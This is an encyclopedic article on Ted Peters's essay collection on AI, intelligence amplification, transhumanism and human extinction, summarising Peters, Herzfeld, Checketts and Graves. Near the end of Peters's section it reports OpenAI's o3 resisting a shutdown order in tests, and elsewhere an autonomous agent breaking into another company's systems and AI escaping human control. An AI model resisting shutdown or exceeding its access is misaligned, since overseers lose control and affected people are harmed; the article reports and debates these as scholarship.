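# "AI and IA: Utopia or Extinction?", the essay collection edited by Ted Peters

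## What is this book, and why does it ask about utopia or extinction?

*AI and IA: Utopia or Extinction?* (2018) is a collection of nine theological, legal and literary essays on artificial intelligence (AI) and intelligence amplification (IA), the use of technology to raise the mental powers of existing humans. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters edited it, and ATF Press of Adelaide, Australia, published it as an issue of *Agathon*, a journal of ethics. The title refers to a common forecast among technological futurists that machines, or humans who have merged with them, will one day far surpass today's humans in intelligence. Some futurists expect utopia to follow, while others fear human extinction. In the scenario behind the title, both could happen together.

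### The editor

Peters is a Lutheran pastor and an emeritus professor at the Graduate Theological Union and Pacific Lutheran Theological Seminary in Berkeley, California, where he taught theology and ethics. He co-edits the journal *Theology and Science*, according to *Ted Peters*, a profile from ISCAST, an Australian society for science and Christianity. Before turning to AI, he worked on genetics. *Dr. Ted Peters*, a profile from the American broadcaster PBS, lists him as principal investigator of a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health on the theological and ethical questions that the Human Genome Initiative raised.

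Peters's interest in extinction is older than his interest in AI or IA. In *Interview with Dr. Ted Peters*, published by AI and Faith, a Seattle-based network of technologists and theologians, he recalls the scientists who began warning in the late 1960s that *Homo sapiens* would die off unless people changed the habits that were ruining the planet. He says he wanted to shout with them, and did. From the futurists of that time he learned to understand present trends, sort the possible futures from the probable ones, and then decide which to prefer. He applied this method first to ecology, then to genetics from 1990, to embryonic stem cells after 1998, and eventually to neuroscience and the hope of enhancing humans through technology. The book's title fits this method because it sets two futures side by side.

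### The volume and its two dates

The library catalogue gives the book fourteen preliminary pages and 171 pages of main text. An editorial by Peters comes first, and the essays follow in this order:

1. Noreen Herzfeld, "The Enchantment of AI"
2. Ted Peters, "Artificial Intelligence, Transhumanism, and Frankenfear"
3. Neville Grant Rochow, "Somnambulating Towards AI Dystopia? The Future of Rights and Freedoms"
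4. Alan Weissenbacher, "Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Amplification: Salvation, Extinction, Faulty Assumptions, and Original Sin"
5. Martinez Hewlett, "AI in Recent Literature"
6. Dan Peterson, "On the Faith of Droids"
7. Rajesh Sampath, "From Heidegger on Technology to an Inclusive Pluralistic Theology"
8. Mark Graves, "AI Reading Theology: Promises and Perils"
9. Levi Checketts, "Idle Hands and the Omega Point: Labor Automation and Catholic Social Teaching"

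Writers cite the book as either 2018 or 2019. It is volume 5 of the journal *Agathon*, for 2018, and its copyright date is also 2018. It went on sale as a book later. A bookseller's listing for the paperback of *AI and IA* (2019) gives 1 September 2019, and the distributor Garratt Publishing gives the same date for the hardcover, which it still labels volume 5 of the journal. Peters uses both years, citing the volume as 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence versus Agape Love* (2019), a paper on spirituality and the posthuman, and as 2019 in a June 2023 column.

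The first of those citations places Herzfeld's essay on pages 1 to 14, so the editorial must be in the preliminary pages and cannot be long. The catalogue lists the editorial without a summary. The publisher's description is the fullest public statement of the book's question, which Peters restated in his 2023 column.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms in that description come from transhumanist writing. Peters explains them in *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* (2019), a journal paper separate from his essay in the volume.

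Artificial intelligence means machines that do things people usually think require intelligence. Peters's everyday example is a robot that vacuums the living-room carpet. Intelligence amplification increases a person's own intelligence. Peters imagines a surgeon implanting a computer chip in someone's brain to give them immediate access to all of Wikipedia, with daily updates by satellite.

In the interview with AI and Faith, Peters uses the entrepreneur Elon Musk to show why the difference matters morally as well as technically. Musk has warned against building a machine so intelligent that it takes over the world and perhaps drives humans extinct. His company Neuralink is also developing deep brain implants for medical therapy. Peters sees no inconsistency. He takes the warning about AI seriously, and he thinks everyone should welcome the implants, because people who can improve human health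 have a duty to do so. He objects to the theory behind IA. Transhumanists, he says, assume that the mind is a pattern of information, so more access to data must mean more intelligence. Peters thinks intelligence belongs to a self, and that a person with Wikipedia in the brain would have more facts but be no more intelligent.

Transhumanism, or H+, is a movement to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Peters quotes at length the transhumanist philosopher Max More, who describes human nature as one point on an evolutionary path and says we owe it no allegiance. The "trans" refers to the transition from human to posthuman, the enhanced or wholly artificial being that transhumanists expect to come next. Peters concedes that nobody has a settled account of what a posthuman would be, but adds that every version involves a large increase in intelligence.

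Superintelligence is an intelligence far above the human level in nearly every respect. Peters allows that it could come through either AI or IA. The Singularity is the predicted threshold at which AI becomes superintelligent and humans can no longer control change. In the usual account, humans build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine designs one more intelligent than itself, and the process repeats until machines direct the further evolution of intelligence and much else. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the idea, expects the threshold around 2045. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in 1992 that the creation of superhuman intelligence would end the human era. Molhoek and Peters (2024) quote this line in *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence*, their briefing for a Berkeley centre on theology and science.

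Peters is critical of transhumanism but not hostile to it. In *Ted Peters*, a short statement for a transhumanist website, he calls himself "a transhumanist sympathizer" with a critical eye and applauds the movement for imagining a better future and working towards it.

### Four questions in a chain

The publisher describes the subject of *AI and IA* as a series of questions, each of which matters only if the answer to the previous one is yes.

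The series begins with the question of whether artificial intelligence is actually intelligent. According to the description, only if it is could technologists go on to their goal of superintelligence, and the next question is whether they could reach it. Superintelligence would then lead, by way of transhumanism, to a posthuman entity that replaces today's human. If all of that is possible, a moral question remains: should a "moderately intelligent human species voluntarily go extinct" so that a more intelligent one can succeed it?

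Peters's answer to the opening question is no. In the 2019 paper he gives several reasons: no computer could handle words whose meaning depends on context, none could leap to an insight, and none had a self that set goals or embraced values. Language models have since overturned the first reason and arguably the second. The third is different because a machine could solve problems better than any human and still lack a self. Peters has relied on this reason more over time. Peters (2025), in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, lists seven marks of natural intelligence: interiority, intentionality, communication, adaptation, problem-solving, self-reflection and judgment. He treats selfhood as the one that stands out.

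That is a problem for the chain. If intelligence requires a self, machines could still outperform or displace people even if the answer to the opening question is "no". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Peters quotes in the 2019 paper, makes almost this point when he says that intelligence is separating from consciousness and that non-conscious intelligence is developing very fast. So the opening question is a poor guide to what engineers can build, but it is much more relevant to the moral question at the end. Any case for making way for a successor depends on the successor being worth something. If there is "nobody home", as Peters puts it, humanity would be giving up its place to a very capable machine that has no life of its own to enjoy.

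Some critics doubt that present AI will lead to superintelligence. Peters (2024), in *Cybertheology and the Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on the computer scientist Erik Larson, who argued in 2021 that forecasts of the Singularity are circular because they presuppose the intelligence needed to build a general intelligence and offer no theory of how it arises. Larson's objection that a theory is missing is weaker as a prediction, since engineers often build things before anyone can explain them. By 2025 Peters had also changed his view of the odds, judging superintelligence "unlikely though not impossible" and reporting that AI developers believed they were close to a feedback loop in which AI creates smarter AI.

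The moral question at the end of the chain is the unusual one. Peters also asks in the 2019 paper, in harsher words, whether it is moral to sacrifice *Homo sapiens* "on the altar of extinction" for the sake of a superintelligent species. The question makes sense only to someone who values intelligence very highly. Peters thinks transhumanists value it above everything else, whereas he puts love first. The publisher's phrase "moderately intelligent" reflects the transhumanist ranking because it judges humanity by intelligence, the one measure on which a successor would be sure to surpass it. The description of the expanded edition, *The Promise and Peril of AI and IA*, takes the question further, to whether the present generation is morally obligated to bring about a future in which humans can take no part.

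### One event, two outcomes

Peters presents utopia and extinction as parts of the same transhumanist future, though the book's title may suggest a choice between them. In *AI Warning* (2023), a June column for the religion website Patheos with the same subtitle as the book, he wrote, "The transhumanist vision includes extinction for us and utopia for our successors." On this reading, the Singularity is a single event in which humans die out and posthumans inherit a world without ageing or ignorance, so its value depends on whose side one takes.

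Kurzweil would dispute the word "extinction". He expects people to move into machines through whole brain emulation, or uploading, in which a scan records the details of a person's brain and a computer then runs them, along with the person's memory, skills and character. He holds that future machines will be human even though they are not biological. If he is right, the species will have changed its material without dying out. Peters doubts this ("Still human? Really?"), and his doubt goes back to the same disagreement about selves and information. Someone who thinks a mind is a pattern will see uploading as survival, while someone who thinks a self needs a living body will think the person has died and been copied. The publisher's phrase, the extinction of the human race "as we know it", is compatible with both views.

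The two routes to superintelligence also differ in how easily their outcome could be described as humanity's own survival. Through IA, some humans might become posthuman in stages, each continuous with the last, whereas an AI successor is a separate thing that humans have made.

### Extinction by plan and extinction by accident

Since 2023, public debate about AI and extinction has mostly concerned a different scenario, in which a system escapes its makers' control and causes an extinction that nobody wanted or consented to. That year, 350 technologists and entrepreneurs signed a statement placing this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Molhoek and Peters point out that Kurzweil was among them. The scenario's resemblance to *Frankenstein* gave Peters the word "Frankenfear" in the title of his essay.

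In a voluntary replacement, by contrast, humans disappear because the plan has worked. Engineers who fear an accident work on alignment, which means keeping an AI system to the goals and values that humans intend. Alignment would not prevent a deliberate replacement, because people who controlled a superintelligence perfectly could still instruct it to produce humanity's successors. Only an argument about what is worth wanting could dissuade them, so theologians and philosophers have a more natural role here than in the engineering problem.

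The two fears overlap. Peters signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter asks whether anyone should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and then asks about losing control of civilization. Peters quotes both questions and writes that transhumanists will gladly take the risk, while the people working in AI laboratories are afraid of it. Kurzweil's signature on the extinction statement suggests that the two groups are not so distinct, since a person can hope for the Singularity and still fear that it will go wrong.

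The accident had become easier to picture by August 2026, when Peters began an instalment of his newsletter, *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson* (2026), with the news that an autonomous OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But the motion under debate was about replacement, the old question of whether society should support AI "even generating a posthuman species". Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a scholar of Jewish thought, opposed it. She calls transhumanism a programme for the planned obsolescence of humanity, a charge Peters had quoted in 2019.

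Arvin Gouw, a medical researcher and theologian who has edited a book with Peters, replied that she conflates separate things. He argued that AI that helps to diagnose cancer is a tool, that an implant that restores movement to a paralysed patient is treatment, and that neither commits anyone to a posthuman future. His reply also applies to the chain of questions in the publisher's description. People could accept the tool and the treatment without going further, even though each step can seem to follow naturally from the one before.

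Peters has come to think that human misuse of AI is a more immediate worry than superintelligence. In the 2023 column he predicts that civilization will succumb to AI's manipulative power long before anyone reaches the Singularity, and he blames human malice. His examples are politicians who spread disinformation, hackers who empty bank accounts, criminals who hold cities to ransom and militaries that design autonomous weapons. They don't need a machine that is intelligent in his sense, and they aren't trying to bring about either utopia or extinction.

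## What does Peters himself argue?

Peters's essay in the volume is "Artificial Intelligence, Transhumanism, and Frankenfear". Reviewers have quoted parts of it from the expanded edition, and he made the same case more fully in two 2019 papers. He argues that AI and IA can do a great deal of good but cannot save anyone, because the trouble with human beings lies in what they want, and more knowledge does not fix that.

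### The chapter and its reprint

The chapter is on pages 15 to 44 of the 2018 volume, according to a note in Molhoek and Peters. They also trace the word "Robotcalypse" to the chapter, where Peters uses it for the threatening side of automation's effect on work.

The expanded edition seems to reprint the chapter in its old place. Brady Beard, a theological librarian who reviewed the expanded edition for AI and Faith, calls it a second edition of the 2018 book. Herzfeld's essay still comes first, and a new essay by the Catholic theologian Brian Patrick Green comes third. Beard quotes Green's essay from page 49, and another reviewer quotes Peters from pages 15, 17 and 43. Those three pages fall within the original chapter's span, so Peters almost certainly kept the chapter at about its old length. He may still have reworded it, including the sentences that reviewers quote.

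On page 15 of the expanded edition, Peters warns against personifying AI. On page 17 he recommends "a healthy dose of Frankenfear, that is, caution". Frankenfear is his word for the fear that a creation will escape its maker. On page 43 he asks whether anyone can seriously believe that a sinful humanity will create something completely sinless. The 2019 papers explain the reasoning that connects these passages most clearly, but they are separate works and may differ from the chapter in detail.

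### From intelligence to love

Peters begins by observing that intelligence serves whatever purpose its owner has. In *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian*, he writes that more intelligence could well increase "the destructive force of evil". He quotes Green, who expects AI to find new ways of doing harm "at the bidding of its human masters", just as human intelligence always has. He also relies on Reinhold Niebuhr, the American theologian who lost his faith in technological progress during an economic depression between two world wars.

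Peters then writes, "The human problem is in the will, not the mind." He calls this problem sin, meaning estrangement from God and neighbour, and holds that people can have all the knowledge they need and still choose evil. This is why he compares transhumanism to Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious teachings in which people are lost through ignorance and saved through knowledge. The Gnostics believed that a divine spark lay smothered in each person until a redeemer came to enlighten it. In Peters's comparison, human intelligence is the transhumanists' spark and the Singularity is their redeemer. If the early Christians were right that the problem is sin, a superintelligent being would still have that problem despite its greater knowledge.

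With his question about sinful makers, Peters extends this from people to their machines. He thinks humans cannot escape their condition by building something better than themselves, because they will bring that condition to the work. In *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity*, Peters (2024) also says that radical life extension, or a mind running for ever on a computer, would "only extend original sin indefinitely".

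Peters believes that agape, the self-giving love of neighbour, can redeem people. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence versus Agape Love*, he argues that if machines are going to surpass human reasoning, philosophers and theologians must either stop treating rationality as the defining feature of humanity or find a way to discredit the expected posthuman future. Peters does both. He says that people learn how to be truly human from love, not from rational intelligence, and he predicts that faith in a posthuman superintelligence will end in the kind of tragedy that follows a false messiah.

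Peters also writes that only divine grace can transform the human will, so agape is not a programme of moral effort that could replace the technological one. Agape and grace fit together in Lutheran theology, where grace is God's own love, given to people who have not earned it.

Peters concludes that "we should be grateful" if research on AI and IA improves the wellbeing of people and the planet. He objects only to the promise of salvation that comes with it.

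### Futurum and adventus

Peters distinguishes two kinds of future, which explains how he can be enthusiastic about inventions and still expect so little from them. *Futurum* is the future that grows out of the present through human effort and natural development. *Adventus* is the future that God brings, which nobody could have predicted from present trends. He told AI and Faith that he loves to connect the two, and he linked his taste for novelty to a verse in Isaiah in which God promises "new heavens and a new earth". He also grew up around invention, as his father was an automotive engineer with twenty-two patents.

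All technology belongs to futurum, including any technology that might produce a superintelligence. Peters therefore has no reason to oppose a new medical device. He objects when someone expects futurum to heal sin, which he thinks only adventus can do. As political evidence, he cites society's response to scientists' warnings about the planet: people heard them and carried on, and more information about the danger did not change what they wanted.

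That example supports only part of the conclusion, that knowledge is not enough. Laws, prices and cheaper alternatives might have changed behaviour where knowledge did not, and those belong to futurum too. A reader has to share Peters's faith to conclude that only God is enough.

### Separate verdicts on AI and IA

Peters worries mainly that AI might escape control or be used by bad people. He is more favorable to IA. In the 2024 paper he largely endorses the "moderate" transhumanism of the philosopher Benedikt Paul Göcke, who would let technology enhance existing human abilities but not replace humans with posthumans. Göcke adds that no enhancement may damage a person's freedom as a moral agent. In *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* (2022), Peters advises Christian theologians to board the transhumanist train and get off when danger approaches. He admits that this worries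 the theologian Celia Deane-Drummond, who has written that she is warier than he is of the slide from enhancement to transhumanism.

Peters's case against the theory behind IA depends on a hypothetical brain implant that holds Wikipedia. If the operation succeeded, the patient could recall the population of Peru or the side effects of a drug without looking anything up. Peters sees no moral problem in that, but he thinks the implant would leave the patient's self, and therefore their intelligence, unchanged.

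Peters is right that facts and intelligence differ. A student who takes an encyclopedia into an examination still has to work out which entry matters. But his own list of the marks of intelligence includes problem-solving and sound judgment, which often depend on knowledge. A doctor who remembers every drug interaction will make better decisions than an equally clever doctor who doesn't. By that list, the implant might raise intelligence a little. He was more careful in the *Ebullient Transhumanist* paper, where he wrote only that the link between information and intelligence "remains to be proven". In the same paper he says that phones are already turning each owner into a "digitized extended self", which is hard to reconcile with his later claim that access to information leaves the self untouched.

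Wikipedia is also an easy target, because it stores facts and transhumanists hope for more than that. In a passage Peters quotes, Kurzweil wants to connect the upper layers of the brain's cortex to the cloud to extend thinking itself. An implant that let someone follow a much longer chain of reasoning would improve problem-solving directly. The appeal to selfhood would not count against it either, since the patient already has a self and the implant would add to that self's powers. Peters would need to rely instead on his argument about the will, that a faster thinker with bad aims can do more damage.

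### Does a maker's flaw pass to the product?

Makers do not generally pass their faults on to what they make. People who make mistakes in arithmetic built calculators that don't, and a short-tempered programmer can write patient software. Sin would be especially hard to pass on in Peters's account, because he locates it in the will and says that computers have no self. A machine without a will could be neither sinful nor sinless. If a machine acquired a will, it might go wrong, but someone would still have to explain how the fault passed from its maker.

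Training data is one way that makers' faults can pass to machines. Molhoek and Peters describe a language model trained on 600,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which picked up the prejudices of the employees who wrote them. They also recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that praised Hitler in 2016, and compare the inheritance of bias to the warning in Exodus that children suffer for their parents' iniquity. These cases show that the bias has ordinary causes, which engineers can look for and reduce, whereas Peters thinks that no human technique can remove sin.

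A better explanation for his purposes is that the flaw can remain in people without ever entering the machine. Peters insists that technology is "only a tool" and that people supply its ends. He finds support in a proposal by the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom to give an AI the goal of following the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere in a multiverse. Peters points out that even then "we would try to give" the machine its goal, so someone must already have decided what is worth wanting. A machine with no flaw of its own would still carry out a malicious instruction. This explanation doesn't require a theory of how machines inherit the flaw, and it agrees with his view that AI has no self. It is weaker when a system pursues a goal that nobody gave it, which is the accident that alignment researchers fear.

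Peters's question also sets a very high standard. Almost anyone would agree that flawed people are unlikely to produce something completely sinless. But they might still produce a successor that is much kinder and wiser than humans, and a transhumanist could settle for that.

Transhumanists could reply more directly that if people lack love, technology might enhance it. Peters quotes Bostrom's picture of future beings who are "autopotent", meaning they have complete power over their inner states and can remould themselves at will. Such beings could presumably reduce their own malice. Braden Molhoek, Peters's co-author on the briefing, answers a modest form of this idea in a passage that the two reproduce. He says that virtues are stable dispositions that people form by habit, and that a greater capacity for moral action does not amount to virtue. The argument from sin suggests a second answer,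 which is that people would choose the edits with the same will that needed editing. Neither answer shows that the attempt must fail, since people with bad habits sometimes choose treatment and improve.

Peters would accept that readers outside the church should test his case, because he practises public theology, which he describes as theology meshed with the wider culture for that culture's benefit. A reader without the theology can still accept his opening point, since nobody needs a doctrine of sin to see that clever people do terrible things, and can agree that more intelligence doesn't guarantee better aims. Such a reader can also rank love above intelligence, as many atheists do. But Peters overstates this view when he says that more love increases peace and harmony whatever the level of intelligence. Loving parents have harmed sick children with useless remedies. His claim that only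 grace can repair the will depends on the theology, and so does adventus. Without these two ideas, his argument implies that people will always need to be cautious, and it offers no promise that history will turn out well.

### Blackford's objection

The rest of Peters's argument may be too obvious to count as criticism. The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford made this objection to an earlier Peters essay, "Transhumanism and the Posthuman Future", published in the online magazine *The Global Spiral* in June 2008. Peters had argued there that transhumanist ideas of progress are naive about the human tendency to turn good into evil. He also wanted enhancement research to go ahead under constant watchfulness.

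Blackford, an atheist with mixed feelings about the transhumanist label, agreed with the advice. In his response for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he called it "a perfectly sensible view" and said he shared it. But he argued that a position transhumanists could hold cannot be a critique of transhumanism. He developed the point in *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, published by Metanexus, which lists six truths about technology that he thought nobody would deny. One is that people will sometimes use new technologies out of malice and typically out of self-interest. He suggested that transhumanists leave such things unsaid because everyone knows them.

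Blackford had three further complaints. First, Peters had built a composite creed out of Kurzweil and the writer Simon Young and attributed it to a diverse movement. Second, Peters had argued that anyone who relies on futurum must believe in progress. Blackford denied this, because a person can expect the future to arise from the present by natural causes and still fear that it will be dreadful. Third, Blackford found the doctrine of sin unrealistic. Peters had offered computer viruses as evidence of a destructive streak in the human mind, and Blackford replied that most computer users don't write viruses and regard the people who do as pests. He added that self-interest within fair rules is not wicked, and that society would be impossible if people were as sinful as Peters thinks.

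Peters's later texts contain material for a reply, though not all of it works. In the *Ebullient Transhumanist* paper, he points out that Kurzweil calls human-level AI "inevitable" and that Young says the same of biotechnological evolution. This shows that some prominent transhumanists held the naive view, but Blackford had already granted this and had asked Peters to criticise those individuals by name instead of the movement.

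Peters's better reply is about scale. In the 2024 paper he says that advances in AI or human capability let malevolent people cause more destruction. Blackford took reassurance from the fact that malicious people are few, but this is reassuring only while a few people can do limited harm, and a technology that increases everyone's powers also increases those of malicious people. In his own example, one virus writer can damage the computers of many people who would never write a virus. Peters's reply needs no theology, and it goes beyond the truism that misuse happens because it implies that the danger grows as the transhumanist programme succeeds. Transhumanists can accept this, but they then have to show that defences will grow as fast as the danger.

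Peters also claims that humanity is *semper* (always) sinful and that no future technology will change this. Most transhumanists would reject that claim, so Blackford could not call it trite, but it depends on the theology that he found no use for.

Peters eventually adopted much of the tone Blackford had asked for. Blackford had urged him to declare himself an ally of the transhumanist movement and a friendly critic where necessary. In his 2020 statement, Peters called himself a sympathizer but still warned that human sin might turn technology to "wanton destruction" before any utopia arrived. He then asked for "a realistic transhumanist zeal", which he said would be great.

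### Is AI really intelligent?

In 2019 Peters denied that AI was intelligent. He granted that machines could calculate faster than the brain, learn from feedback and do "marvelous things", but judged that they fell short of human intelligence. He relied on Herzfeld, a computer scientist and theologian, who had written in 2002 that intelligent computers might never exist. Molhoek and Peters quoted her again in the 2025 revision of their briefing, from her essay in the 2018 volume, where she wrote that computers able to think as humans do, with the same versatility, were unlikely "for many, many years, if ever".

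That forecast has held up poorly. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR reported that this length was about an hour for the best model of the time and had been doubling about every seven months. The tasks are mostly software work, so they do not cover the full range of human ability. But even an hour of skilled work involves planning, noticing mistakes and changing course, and a machine could not do it by fast calculation alone.

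Mathematics is a harder test of Peters's claim that no computer can leap to an insight. In July 2025, AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. That score is enough for a gold medal. Contestants must write full proofs for problems they have not seen before, and no set procedure leads to the answers. People would say that a student who wrote the same proofs had insight.

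These results refute the idea that AI merely calculates quickly, and they make it hard to argue that general ability is far off. They do not show whether the machine has an inner life, or whether there is, in Peters's phrase, anybody home. METR counts finished tasks and Olympiad graders mark proofs, and an inner life would not change either result. The results only partly contradict his remark that computers set no goals. An agent working through a long task sets its own smaller goals, but a person usually chose the task.

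Peters can therefore keep his denial by basing it entirely on selfhood, but that makes it harder to explain Frankenfear through the Frankenstein story. Frankenstein's creature frightens people partly because it has a will and a grievance, and Peters tells his readers not to personify AI. His caution makes more sense when he directs it at the people who build and use the machines, and at systems that could do harm without intent.

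He has since become less sure that AI has no self. In *AI and Public Theology* (2025), a column for Patheos, he reported that OpenAI's o3 model had refused to shut down when ordered, in tests by the nonprofit laboratory Palisade Research, and he called this "the first sign of an emergent AI self or ego". The evidence is thin, because a system with no self may resist shutdown if it was trained to finish tasks and shutdown would stop the task. By the standard in the briefing, a self would also need awareness and intentions that arise from within.

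Molhoek and Peters say that if a machine ever met that standard, people would have to consider whether they could still use it merely as a tool. It would also be the first machine to which Peters's question about sin could literally apply.

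## What do the other eight contributors argue?

Peters is mostly concerned with where AI might lead and what bad people might do with it. Noreen Herzfeld and Levi Checketts begin closer to ordinary life. Herzfeld writes about how the idea of AI already affects the people who believe in it, and Checketts asks what people should do if machines take over their work. Their essays are the best documented of the other eight. Herzfeld's is described in a review of the expanded edition, and Checketts's has a published abstract.

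### Herzfeld and the broom

In his review, Beard quotes Herzfeld's claim in "The Enchantment of AI" that the idea of AI "enchants us, obscuring its true risks" and leads many people into magical thinking. His main example is personification. People who treat a program as a person stop noticing how it disrupts the face-to-face relationships that, in his summary, whole economic and political systems depend on. For example, a loan officer who meets an applicant can hear why last year's income fell. If a scoring program replaces the meeting, nobody listens to the applicant, though the bank may still make sound loans.

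Beard adds that the enchantment lets people imagine a machine with no humans behind it. He compares that imagined machine to Charles, a robot in Adrian Tchaikovsky's novel *Service Model* that runs without human intervention or moral guidance. Real systems have owners and developers, and people who forget this will also forget whom to hold responsible.

Herzfeld (2018) developed the comparison with magic in *The Sorcery of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a blog post from the same year as the essay. The post likens AI to the broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse, the sorcerer's apprentice, casts a spell on the broom to make it fill a water tank, then falls asleep dreaming of power and glory. Because the broom has only that one instruction, it keeps bringing water until the workshop floods, and Mickey doesn't know how to stop it.

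The post responds to an article by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Herzfeld shares three of his worries. One is that an AI system may carry out an instruction without understanding the context that gives the instruction its meaning, as the broom did. Another is that AI may change how people think about their own activities. Kissinger noted that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, does not play as humans do. Herzfeld fears that people will come to value only the measurable result, in Go and elsewhere. She points out that Mickey never considered the exercise he was losing or the pleasure of looking at the sky on the way to the well.

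The third worry is that nobody fully knows what a machine-learning program has learned. Herzfeld retells a story she admits may be apocryphal, about a US Defense Department program trained to find hidden tanks in photographs. All the tank photographs in the first set were taken on cloudy days, so the program learned to recognise the weather and failed on new pictures.

She rejects Kissinger's further claim that AI sets its own objectives. She replies that people tell AI what to do, and that it cannot have a will of its own because that would require knowing what it is doing and wanting to do it.

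Peters also denies that AI has a self, but Herzfeld's version of the point shifts the focus away from extinction. The publisher's chain of questions depends on AI being really intelligent, whereas people can be enchanted by a program that understands nothing. They can grow attached to it and neglect their neighbours for it. Debates about whether humanity should make way for a godlike successor may even add to the enchantment by distracting people from the companies that run today's machines.

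The broom supports Herzfeld's case less well than it first appears, because engineers who fear a catastrophe tell almost the same story, about a system that follows its instructions too well and that nobody can stop. The broom caused a flood without having a will, and a far more capable broom could cause a far worse one. Herzfeld's comparison is a good argument against the idea that machines will rebel, but it gives no reason to think that accidents will stay small. Her doubt that computers would soon think as humans do was such a reason, but that doubt is now much harder to defend.

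Herzfeld's concern with relationships has a theological source. In *The Artifice of Intelligence* (2023), she asks whether people can have authentic relationships with an AI and how its presence changes their relationships with one another. She draws on Karl Barth, the Swiss Protestant theologian, who located the image of God in relationship rather than reason. In a fully human encounter, according to Barth, two people look each other in the eye, speak and listen to each other, help each other, and do all this gladly. A chatbot can converse and help, but on Herzfeld's account it cannot do either gladly because it has no desires.

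Herzfeld therefore worries that people will prefer the company of machines. Growing machine intelligence does not in itself trouble her, as it would someone who defines humanity by its intelligence.

### Checketts and three views of work

Checketts, an ethicist at Hong Kong Baptist University, discusses the place of work in a good Christian life. In the abstract of *Idle Hands and the Omega Point* (2018), he distinguishes three views of labour in Roman Catholic thought: as drudgery, as a dignified calling and as an obstacle. He explains a very similar scheme in *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and Christian Work in a Post-Labor Society*, an undated later article for AI and Faith, which may differ from the chapter in detail.

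The drudgery view comes from Augustine's doctrine of original sin. On this view, God punished Adam by making him work for his food, and this punishment benefits people by keeping them from laziness and vice. Checketts's example is the economist and Anglican priest Thomas Malthus, who thought people needed the link between work and survival to overcome their taste for idleness. If he was right, automation harms people even when it makes them richer.

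Catholic social teaching, the church's doctrine on economic and political life, treats work as a calling. God works in the first chapter of Genesis and calls the result very good, so people made in God's image glorify God when they support their communities, care for their families and make things they can be proud of. On this view, automation is troubling because it takes away opportunities for such work, though not necessarily all of them, since an artist's work has dignity even though nobody needs it to survive.

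Those who see labour as an obstacle welcome automation. Checketts associates this view with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, who thought science had advanced quickly in recent centuries partly because machines had freed more people to work with their minds.

The Omega Point in the chapter's title is Teilhard's name for the goal of evolution. He held that matter becomes more conscious as its organisation becomes more complex. Life spread across the earth, followed by thought, which formed what he called the noosphere, a layer of minds linked by communication and shared knowledge. Teilhard expected these minds to draw closer until they reached a final unity in God, which he identified with Christ. Each person would become more fully themselves in that unity instead of dissolving into it.

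The Omega Point resembles the Singularity, which Checketts lists among the chapter's keywords. Both describe a threshold at the end of a long rise in intelligence. But in Teilhard's version love unites humanity, which reaches the threshold itself instead of giving way to a successor. The Omega Point also combines Peters's two kinds of future. Evolution grows towards it, as in *futurum*, while God draws evolution from ahead, as in *adventus*.

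In the article, Checketts takes a position between Teilhard and Catholic social teaching. He thinks Christians "can and should make peace with the possibility of an end to drudgery", because there will be work for them until God's kingdom is complete. People who no longer had to earn a living could teach, make art, pray, nurse the sick or visit prisoners. He points out that the early church set some people apart to preach and others to give material help. The chapter's abstract gives a similar conclusion, that Catholics must promote a future of dignified labour dedicated to love of neighbour and God.

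In his abstract, Checketts raises two problems with this future: the distribution of resources and idleness. Distribution has to come first. He writes in the article that full automation would separate human survival from human labour for the first time in history, but it would do so only for people who received a share of what the machines produced. A warehouse worker who loses a wage and owns no robots still has rent to pay, and is in no position to take up unpaid works of mercy.

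Idleness is harder to solve with money. Checketts describes what Christians ought to do with free time, but many people might use it differently. Malthus would have predicted this, and so would Peters, because a shorter working week would not change what people want.

AI may also take over some of the work that Checketts hopes people will turn to, since it already tutors students and makes pictures. Whether that matters depends on why people do the work. A machine could provide the meal a hungry person needs, but a prisoner needs a person to visit. Checketts's proposal is safest with work like prison visiting, and Herzfeld's account of relationship explains why.

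Checketts's article opens with an old World Economic Forum forecast that around half of human jobs would be "subject to automation" within a year. Jobs that machines could do won't necessarily disappear, and nobody knows how many will. Checketts grants that new technologies inevitably create new kinds of work, but he thinks AI may be different because a factory of robots supervised by AI could remove nearly all human labour from manufacturing.

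### Graves on machines that read theology

Mark Graves, research director of AI and Faith, has a doctorate in computer science and master's degrees from two theological schools in Berkeley. His essay, "AI Reading Theology: Promises and Perils", predates today's language models, and he has said a good deal about the subject since. The library catalogue lists the essay without a summary.

In ReligionWise's *Religion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast interview from about three years after ChatGPT's release, Graves recalls realising, while working on a study of care and compassion, that he could use AI tools to understand theological texts. He says that ChatGPT then changed the relationship between AI and theology, because AI had reached the point where theologians needed to address its developers. Graves had already begun to do this in *Theological Foundations for Moral Artificial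 Intelligence* (2022), which argued that moral theology could guide developers in combining different approaches to AI towards a morally good end.

In the interview, Graves sees some good in religious chatbots. Someone embarrassed to ask a priest a simple question may ask a chatbot first, and then find it easier to approach the priest. This complicates Herzfeld's worry, since the chatbot would lead someone towards a human relationship. But Graves thinks it unethical to present an app as a biblical character. He also warns that people naturally trust anything that converses well, while language models are bad at indicating when they lack an answer and referring the user to someone better qualified.

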